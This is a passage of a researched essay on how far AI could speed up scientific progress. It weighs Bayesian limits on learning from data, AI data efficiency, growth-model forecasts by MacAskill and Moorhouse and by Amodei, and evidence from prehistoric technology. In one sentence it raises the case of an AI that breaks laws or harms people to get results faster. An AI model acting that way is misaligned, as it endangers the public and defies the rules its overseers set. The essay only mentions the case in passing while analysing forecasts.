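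Real scientists have faced the same difficulty even with much better data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of light by supposing that objects shrink as they move through an invisible medium, the ether. Einstein's special theory of relativity did without the ether. At first the two theories explained the known experiments about equally well.

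### Inventing a theory and knowing that it is true

The physicist argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", and perhaps not the leading one. The physicist takes him to mean that the frames would make the theory fairly probable, and remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation without having deduced it.

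Probability theory separates the two things clearly. Bayes' rule compares two theories as follows:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under theory A ÷ probability of the data under theory B)

Suppose a reasoner starts out thinking Newton's theory a thousand times more likely than Einstein's. If both predict the three frames equally well, the ratio in brackets is 1, and the odds stay at a thousand to one in Newton's favour however long the reasoner thinks. If a measurement of Mercury's orbit is a million times more probable under Einstein's theory, the odds become a thousand to one in Einstein's favour. The reasoner can produce the theories and work out their predictions by thinking, but the data cannot separate the theories where those predictions agree.

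The best reply in the comments concerns the odds each theory should start with. The commenter points out that general relativity predicts almost exactly what Newton's law does for everyday objects, so observing that behaviour doesn't favour Newton. A reasoner who knew the geometry of curved space as well as we know flat space might find Einstein's theory just as simple. The physicist answers that Newton's theory takes far fewer lines of code to simulate. The commenter replies that a law can be short to state but slow to compute, and that only the length of the statement matters here.

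The physicist then conceded that general relativity might count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, though not for someone who had seen three frames. The commenter was not defending the three-frame claim. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) supports this compromise with a formal measure of how well a new theory agrees with established principles. General relativity scores very badly against the physics of 1900, but it scores better than Newton's theory against special relativity. So the starting odds that make general relativity look natural depend on decades of experiments with light and electricity.

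Another exchange concerns Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the shortest. A commenter objects that the law of gravity alone doesn't predict any pixels, so the hypothesis must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes much longer than stating the law. The reasoner might therefore prefer a stranger law that needed less description. Someone else guesses that the description would fit into about a megabyte, so a few pictures might contain enough data to identify it. Nobody in the discussion could settle this, and the ideal reasoner would in any case need unlimited computing power.

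Inventing the right hypothesis is still very valuable, because a researcher can use it to choose which experiment to do. Einstein's theory gave astronomers a reason to photograph stars beside an eclipsed Sun, which few would otherwise have had. If a researcher has a thousand equally likely theories and can always find a yes-or-no test that splits the remaining ones in half, ten tests are enough, whereas testing the theories one by one may take 999. Anissimov's ratio is therefore possible in principle, at least if the researcher's list includes the right theory and the researcher can carry out the tests that divide it evenly.

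### Facts on which the data do not depend

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to how much can be learned from data. In *That Alien Message* he writes that one more bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. He thinks people who cite such limits wrongly assume that humans are already close to them.

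He is probably right about the amount of data. One commenter on the falling-apple post recalls his estimate that the laws of physics would take only about 500 bits to write down, and each grid in the story contains more than four million. But even millions of bits don't help if they are about something other than those laws. The physicist notes that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records almost nothing useful.

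If the available data would be the same whether or not a claim is true, no mind can work out from those data whether the claim is true. This follows from Bayes' rule. Someone has to make an observation that would come out differently in the two cases.

The rule still allows a mind to learn a fact from data that depend on it only indirectly. Nobody has measured how a newly designed pigment fades, but its atoms obey laws that chemists have tested on thousands of other substances. A mind with enough computing power might calculate the fading from those laws. In such a case the experiment saves computation, and a better mind could sometimes do without it.

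Such calculations also have limits. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny initial differences grow until they determine the outcome. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, but could not recover information that chaos has made unpredictable. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 reply to the webcam claim, argues that a mind must build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

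As the physicist admits, a real AI would not have to deduce general relativity from an apple, because it could look the theory up.

### How efficiently current AI learns

The argument also assumes that more capable minds learn more from each observation. Current AI is a poor example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments, which is fifty thousand to a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of everyday experience as practice.

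Patel doubts that larger models would close the gap. In a standard formula for how language models improve, one part of the error shrinks as the model grows and another as the data grow. Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed to reach the same overall error only about tenfold. The formula describes existing kinds of model, but a different design might do much better. Human brains show that far greater data efficiency is possible. Patel says AI companies hope to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve the problem.

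These figures concern training, but a trained model can also learn from a handful of results it is given, which is closer to what a scientist does. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind: train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes several related attempts. One researcher trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. The failure may be due more to poor training than to poor reasoning, because far less text survives from before 1900 than modern models train on.

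The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave another model ample data on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed the same simple Newtonian laws. According to 张, the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to have found general relativity by spotting patterns, and must have leapt to new assumptions before working out their consequences. Zahavy thus agrees with Yudkowsky about how much a great mind can do with little data, but holds that language models cannot make such leaps because of how they work. That claim about language models now looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, although it combined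 ideas already in the literature.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) tests discovery by experiment more directly. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds with invented laws so that models could not recall the answers. Each world had about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. The models proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and revised their theories for up to 24 hours, and each model was scored on the best of its three attempts.

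OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in a world of causal relationships. In the worlds of physics, ecology and genetics, neither found more than three, and no model found some of the rules. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so these gaps may not last. The agency did not penalise wrong rules or compare the models with human scientists, so its results don't show whether the models needed fewer experiments than a person would.

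In a separate task, ARIA charged the models for each experiment as they searched for the best mixture of 40 ingredients. Some versions could write their own optimisation programs or keep notes on good strategies between attempts. These additions helped surprisingly little by themselves, and the models sometimes spent long stretches debugging their programs.

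## The case for a large but limited acceleration

Even if an AI needed nearly as many experiments as people do, progress could still be very fast by historical standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for this in the Forethought paper, estimating that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. People would still think at their usual speed, so they would have to respond to events as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

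### How much thinking there would be

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to match the contribution of all AI systems together. In 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would allow the number of equally capable AIs to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by at most 4 percent.

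They don't assume that this pace will last. Their forecasts cover the ten years after AI research effort catches up with human effort, which they think likely to happen within two decades. In the conservative forecast, power shortages stop training runs from growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power for running models doubles each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive forecast, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold. (At one point Forethought gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but the growth rates in its table produce ten million.)

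Even the conservative forecast could be too high. It is based on every gain in training efficiency producing an equal gain in the number of AIs that the same computer can run. According to a footnote, doubling that number may take a fourfold gain in training efficiency. At that rate, effort would grow only 100,000-fold. In their Forethought web version, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that larger training runs might start to bring much smaller improvements.

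### How much thinking a century of progress takes

To turn effort into progress, they use an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The level of technology here means how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers achieve only about 32 times as much at any one time. The exponent 2.4 reflects the tendency to find the easy ideas first, which makes further growth about five times harder with each doubling of technology.

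If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technological growth in the equation settles at 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Over a century, this raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold. To make the same progress in a decade, technology must grow ten times as fast, which requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow 40 percent a year instead of 4, because ideas become harder to find more quickly. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In practice effort would rise gradually, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to about a thousandfold, or one doubling a year.

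Solving the equation exactly gives a somewhat higher figure. Effort must grow about 2,700-fold to produce a century of progress in the decade, while one doubling a year produces about 81 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to have calculated in yearly steps, crediting each year with the effort reached at its end. The error hardly matters if effort really grows ten-million-fold, since they estimate more than 300 years of progress in that case and the exact solution gives 280.

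The calculation so far leaves out experiments and physical equipment. To allow for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the required effort by ten, from a thousandfold increase to a ten-thousandfold one. The conservative forecast is still a thousand times larger than this.

### Whether thinking can pay for the wait

The factor of ten has some support from a second equation, in a footnote to the Forethought paper:

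research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes to labour. If laboratories and experiments do not grow at all, a thousandfold increase in research effort requires about 19,000 times as much thinking, so the allowance should be nearer twenty than ten. Even the larger allowance is also small compared with ten million.

The form of the equation matters much more than the size of the allowance. The equation implies that a research programme that lost 99.9 percent of its experiments could fully make up for the loss with 19 times as much thinking. This is hard to believe of drug research, or of most laboratory science. Economists call the ease with which one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments, the *elasticity of substitution*. Here it equals one, which means that enough thinking can make up for any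 shortage of experiments, as long as there are some.

A fixed multiplier is therefore a reasonable way to represent a difficulty that researchers can overcome with more thought, such as by designing a better experiment or extracting more from old data, but it is wrong for a wait that thought cannot shorten, such as a two-year study of ageing in mice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this problem in another footnote, which they credit to a suggestion by Phil Trammell. As the number of AI researchers grows, they might do the work that can proceed in parallel first, leaving more and more work that has to wait for experiments done one after another. To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase then makes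 progress only 13 times faster. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

That 13-fold rate would come only at the end of the decade, when effort reached its peak. Working through the whole decade, with effort growing steadily, gives the following amounts of progress, in years at the normal rate:

| How thinking and experiments combine | Effort grows 1,000-fold | Effort grows ten-million-fold | Effort grows hundred-trillion-fold |
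|---|---|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 81 | 280 | 660 |
| Experiments stay fixed, but thinking can replace them | 46 | 170 | 430 |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas no harder to find | 36 | 70 | 131 |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas get harder to find | 24 | 38 | 53 |

The estimate of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends mainly on the assumption that thinking can keep replacing experiments. If it can, even the conservative forecast of AI growth is more than enough. If returns are logarithmic and ideas get harder to find, even the aggressive forecast falls well short of a century. Yet 38 years of progress in ten would still be almost four times the normal rate, which few institutions would consider slow. None of these equations includes an absolute limit. If they did, the columns of the table would show the same result once there was enough thinking to reach that limit.

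MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect a century of progress anyway. One is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest of them. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation might advance enough to compensate. This is a good reply to the claim that a few slow experiments would hold everything back, but a century of progress without new medicines would be very different from the last one. They also acknowledge that averaging is not straightforward, because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

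They also expect people to run more and better experiments. Designing the most useful experiment and analysing its results would justify the equivalent of millions of years of human work. Human workers, perhaps managed by AI, could move into laboratories, and robots could later take over. In a rough example, automated factories that build more factories double in number every two and a half years. If laboratory capacity grew as fast, it would increase 16-fold in a decade, which would greatly raise throughput without reducing latency.

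Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for fixed lags of a few years before more thinking leads to new technology. They say these would delay the fast decade without cancelling it. That is right if the wait comes only once, at the beginning, but the lags add up if each round of discoveries brings its own wait.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar estimate for biology without using an economic model. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

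To find out where between these extremes the truth lies, Amodei proposes estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would benefit from more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly leave intelligence with little to do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
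- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead, even with far more computing power.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Only the last of these is completely fixed. Over time, an AI might develop cell tests that replace animal tests, or help build a larger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He thinks this will probably happen but matter less than many people expect, because the outside limits would remain.

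### Why tenfold

Amodei roughly estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope, made at a rate of about one a year. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase that rate at least tenfold, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

He offers three pieces of evidence that talent is the limiting factor. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, many of the projects were small and poorly funded, and some discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example of a late discovery is the use of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to edit genes. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see this use.

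The example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments first showed that they helped bacteria fight viruses in 2007. The gene-editing tool followed only five years later. A cleverer reader of the early papers might have guessed the function sooner, especially as more genomes became available, but would still have needed experiments to confirm it and to find the parts that make the tool work. Repeated success by the same people is also ambiguous evidence, since successful scientists attract better students and get better-equipped laboratories.

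Amodei is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because it would require too many things to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. He thinks every line of research includes some minimum number of experiments that logic cannot replace, and that each takes a certain amount of time. But he also thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He is therefore open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years.

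This is consistent if the limit is a fixed delay, even though a thousand years in ten is also a hundredfold speed-up. Suppose every discovery takes five experiments in a row and each experiment takes a year. With enough laboratories, biologists could make a hundred or even a thousand such discoveries in five years, but none in one year. A fixed delay therefore represents waiting better than multiplying the required effort by ten does. But if each century's discoveries built on those of the century before, the chain of experiments would grow with the amount of progress, and ten years would not be enough for a thousand years of progress.

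### Clinical trials

The longest waits in medicine are usually for clinical trials, which OpenAI says now take nearly seven and a half years on average. Amodei accepts that regulators cause some of this delay, but attributes much of it to drugs that barely work. A typical new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes very large studies. As a rule of thumb, a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Amodei thinks highly effective drugs could go from start to finish in about a year, and notes that the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were approved in nine months.

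Those vaccines were a favourable case because the virus was spreading so widely that researchers could see within months whether vaccinated people were falling ill less often. A treatment meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease might be just as effective, but if participants would otherwise develop the disease in ten years, a trial would still take years to show whether the treatment worked. A larger effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs more reliably than it reduces the time each must be followed.

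Amodei hopes that more accurate tests on cells and animals will reduce the need for repeated trials. For ageing, he thinks the most important step might be to find reliable signs in the body of how fast a person is ageing, so that researchers would not have to wait for people to die. But researchers would still have to check those signs against actual lifespans. In a footnote, he admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without yet knowing it.

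### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has kept to his estimate of the speed-up. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of powerful AI unchanged. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) quotes Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, citing the forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. The partnerships use AI to speed up analysis, annotation and coordination, which can take up years of a project but don't include waiting for cells or animals to grow.

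Amodei's claims about disease have become bolder. In September 2026, after Anthropic's AI, Claude, found what may be a new mechanism for editing genes, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (Jiemian News, 2026) reports his condition that researchers would have to be able to use AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

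He left out that condition in a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes him predicting that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", though he said this depended on handling AI's risks well.

The forecast in the video is stronger than the reasoning in his 2024 essay supports, although the date has hardly changed. In the essay, he wrote of achieving his medical goals in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036, and the date in the video is also 2036 at the latest. But in the essay he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and predicted cures for most but not all mental illness.

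### Fast fields and slow ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They expect less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Amodei agrees about particle physics but puts biology, medicine and neuroscience among the fields that AI would transform most. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions hinder it, and even less confident that AI would improve government.

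The two estimates are therefore different claims, though both involve a factor of about ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse's average could be right even if medicine made no progress at all. Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up in a field full of slow experiments, so his forecast is a much harder test of whether intelligence can overcome them.

### Too fast or too slow

Doctors and drug companies mostly object that the medical forecast is too fast. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. In *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Shrivastav quotes pharmaceutical executives who argue that AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, adds in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026)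 that cancer is more than one disease.

The arithmetic supports them if trials stay as they are. A drug that takes seven and a half years to test would have to enter trials by mid-2029 to produce results before Amodei's deadline. Manufacturers would then have to make it and doctors prescribe it before any disease disappeared. This is a stronger objection to the promise of cures than to the estimate of research speed, because biologists could make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade and most of the resulting drugs could still be in trials when it ended.

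MacAskill and Moorhouse take slow institutions into account. They note that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. But they expect countries to feel strong pressure to loosen rules that hold back growth, since a country that did so could soon overtake the rest. This argument is more convincing for factories than for medicine, where patients and doctors also want evidence that a drug is safe.

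People who expect AI to remove the limits object that both estimates are too low. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* forecasts that automated researchers could improve the efficiency of AI 100,000-fold in a year, equal to a decade of progress at the earlier rate. If the resulting AI were far more capable than any human, an equation fitted to the work of human researchers might be a poor guide to what it could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this. They don't estimate how much faster research effort would grow once AIs became smarter than people as well as more numerous, and they allow that a century of progress in a decade may be an understatement.

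Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most limits eventually, but he gives no firm reason why this should take a decade rather than two years, so his argument also allows for a faster outcome. The best reason to expect the longer time is that the workarounds themselves require physical work. Somebody has to build the new accelerator, grow the cells for the new test, and check that the test predicts what happens in patients. An AI could shorten each of these steps, but it would have to complete at least one round at close to the old speed before it could benefit from the faster methods.

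The human constraints on Amodei's list would slow harmful uses of AI less, as Cotra pointed out about regulation. Amodei assumes an AI that would not break laws or harm people to get results faster, and he treats an AI that would as a separate problem.

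## What actually held back early human technology

Trial and error can be slow for several reasons, which complicates the sceptical argument's claim that human power grew slowly because it depended on trial and error in the physical world. A village potter might have to wait three days for each firing, and that delay does come from the speed of the physical world. Other problems do not. The village might have only one potter, who might die without teaching anyone. Or the potter might change the clay, the glaze and the fuel all at once and never find out which of them cracked the pots.

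Archaeologists add two explanations that have little to do with experiments. The Ice Age climate may have been too unstable for farming, and human brains may have reached their modern form late.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The world answered slowly | Crafts with quick feedback improve quickly, and the others improve about as fast as feedback allows |
| Few people were trying | Larger populations invent more |
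| People lost results or did not share them | Small or isolated groups lose techniques, and some techniques vanish and return |
| People learned little from each attempt | Skilled makers misunderstand their own tools, and improvements take many trials |
| The climate was too unstable | Farming begins in several regions soon after the climate settles |
| Brains changed late | Technology changes for good soon after brains do |

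More than one of these can be true, and they can reinforce each other. For example, a craft that few people practise is also easier to lose.

### Stone tools

Stone tools improved slowly even though someone who strikes a flake from a stone sees the result immediately, which suggests that slow feedback was not the main obstacle. Early humans began making handaxes, large teardrop-shaped tools worked on both faces, about 1.75 million years ago. According to *The acheulean handaxe*, these did not disappear until between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Even a thousand people at a time, each making one handaxe a week, would have made about 52 billion in a million years. Later handaxes are often thinner and more regular, but that is little improvement for so many attempts.

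Learning whether a new shape is better for butchering an animal takes a toolmaker longer, but still days rather than centuries. A bigger problem with the example is that most handaxe makers belonged to earlier species with smaller brains. *The Acheulean handaxe* argues that they may have inherited part of the technique genetically, as many birds inherit part of their song. Handaxes show that quick feedback is not enough for progress, but not what was missing.

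*Complexity and technological evolution* describes how Moore and colleagues counted the blows that went into 11,667 stone artefacts, made between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The median number of blows stayed the same throughout, even though the small species *Homo floresiensis* made the older tools and modern humans made the later ones. Modern humans did choose different stone and flake it differently, so the count doesn't capture every change in toolmaking. They may also have had little reason to look for something better, since a sharp flake cuts meat well.

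### Cereals

Farming suits the sceptical argument much better, because most cereals give only one harvest a year. The ears of wild wheat and barley break apart when ripe and scatter their grain, while domesticated ears stay whole until someone threshes them, so domesticated plants depend on people to sow them. Scars on excavated grains and ears show whether a plant was wild or domesticated, so archaeologists can trace the change.

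In 1990, the archaeobotanists Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies estimated how quickly people could have domesticated einkorn, an early kind of wheat. They grew wild einkorn, harvested it by ancient methods, and measured how strongly each method favoured plants with tough ears. From these measurements they calculated that people could have domesticated the plant in 20 to 200 years without intending to. People would have had to cut the nearly ripe ears with sickles, or pull up the plants, and sow the grain on fresh ground.

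A simplified calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose one plant in a million has tough ears and its offspring do too, since einkorn mostly fertilises itself. If the harvest captures twice as large a share of the grain from tough-eared plants as from others, tough-eared plants will make up 99 percent of the crop after 27 harvests. With an advantage of 10 percent, it takes about 190 harvests, and with 1 percent, about 1,850.

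The archaeological record looks more like the last of these. The change took roughly two to three thousand years in south-west Asia. In eastern China, Dorian Fuller and colleagues found that the share of domesticated rice at the Tianluoshan site rose only from 27 to 39 percent in about 300 years, which by the same arithmetic is an advantage of about 0.2 percent per harvest.

Researchers have offered several reasons for the gap. Early farmers may have harvested their crops green, before the ears began to shatter, or beaten the ripe ears over baskets, which collects the loose grain and leaves the tough ears behind. Fallen grain would have sprouted in the same field the next year. After a bad harvest, people may have fetched new seed from wild stands. All of these would have weakened the effect of each harvest without making harvests less frequent.

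The yearly wait for a harvest therefore accounts for perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the time domestication took. Most of the rest seems to have passed because nobody was trying to produce tough ears. A breeder who knew what to look for could have searched a large field for ears that were still whole after the others had shattered, and sown only those. If each grain sown produced ten more, the descendants of a single plant could have filled a field with a million plants in six harvests. Knowledge could therefore have eliminated nearly all of the waiting except those six years.

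### What people learned from each attempt

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that technology came mostly from cumulative culture and much less from individual reasoning. In this account, each generation copies what seems to work and adds some lucky mistakes and a few insights. He also thinks culture drove the growth of the human brain, because people with larger brains could learn more of what others knew.

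In one of Henrich's examples, an American expedition led by Isaac Strain entered the forests of Panama in 1854 and ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. The 27 men were experienced in the wild, but after their fish hook broke they could not make hooks, spears and traps like the Cuna's. They also repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the others.

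People can also benefit from a technique without knowing what it does. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deadly disease. When researchers asked why, people said it was their custom. Europeans adopted the maize but not the ash, and pellagra later became common in parts of Europe. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the general point that people who know why a technique works can adapt it when their materials or surroundings change.

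Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this account in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions. Students worked in chains of five. Each had five trials to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two settings and speeds to the next student. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, with a maximum of about 154. Yet when the researchers showed the students pairs of wheels and asked which was faster, the first in each chain averaged 4.6 correct answers out of ten, and the last averaged 4.5.

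In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 received one that covered only a single factor, and 18 received one that covered neither. Students whose theory covered a single factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and learned less about the other factor.

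In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They had suspected a fault in the original test. As *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains, each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was never correct. Students who assumed all three answers were correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. The new tests left out that option.

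Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 participants. The written theories improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the question test were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but the test asked them to compare wheels. They also doubt that students moving weights on a screen can tell us much about people who made tools to survive.

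The students therefore probably understood more than the first test suggested. They must also have started with useful intuitions, since the wheel has 20,736 possible settings and each chain had only 25 trials. But none of the three versions measured how many trials good understanding would have saved. Someone who knew both principles and the dimensions of the wheel could have calculated a nearly ideal setting before the first trial. The experiments show that people can improve a technology with little understanding, but they don't rule out that better understanding would have made them faster.

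Evidence from working toolmakers avoids some of these problems. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps of the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow. The makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow's design but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom rather than improve performance.

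The older men understood bows no better than the younger ones. Hadza boys start making bows as young as three, and an archer sees almost at once where an arrow goes, so these men had decades of practice with very quick feedback. Practice made them good at making and using bows, but it did not reliably teach them why a bow works. We would expect this if people learned little about causes from each attempt. Part of the reason may be that two handmade bows differ in many ways at once, so a hunter rarely sees the effect of changing only one thing.

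It is easier to figure out how to make simple objects. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people planned and made baskets for the first time, and those who worked alone refined their designs over later attempts. The paper presents this as evidence that reasoning about causes matters. Such reasoning probably helped early humans less as their tools became more complicated.

### Small groups and lost skills

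Before farming, the world probably had between one and ten million people, most of whom spent much of their time getting food. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* points out that a larger population could help technology advance, because it contains more people who might invent something and is less likely to lose an invention, since more people know how to make it.

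Tasmania is the most famous example of a society that may have lost technology. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while mainland Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more. Seven thousand years ago, stone tools at Rocky Cape outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1. Three thousand years later the ratio was 15 to 1, and bone tools then disappeared entirely. Fish bones disappeared too, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

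To explain such losses, Henrich built a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, and β measures how much the copies vary. For a group of N learners, the average skill changes in each generation as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm:

change in average skill = β × (0.577 + ln N) − α

A larger group is more likely to include someone who happens to do better than the original, and everyone can then copy that person. If α is five times β, a group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill, α might be seven times β, and the group would need about 620 learners. At nine times β, it would need about 4,550. A group that shrank from 5,000 learners to 1,000 would therefore lose its hardest skills but keep the easier ones. However, the rate of improvement grows with the logarithm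 of group size, so each doubling of the group adds only the same amount to that rate.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the example. They argued that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that group size has no effect if everyone does so. They also argued that bone points are the only tools we know the Tasmanians stopped making. Bone points were easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that the Tasmanians made afterwards, so lack of skill probably isn't why they stopped.

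Vaesen and colleagues then looked for studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and found eight. Two linked larger populations to more complex technology, and six did not. In four of those six, complexity was related only to environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food.

In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues pointed out that the model allows for learning from parents. If people copy the best person even occasionally, the same groups still gain or lose skills, but more slowly. They also objected that the negative studies had counted the members of each group, when the theory is about the number of people who share information. Several small groups that exchange ideas may act as one large group. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures how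 much information groups share.

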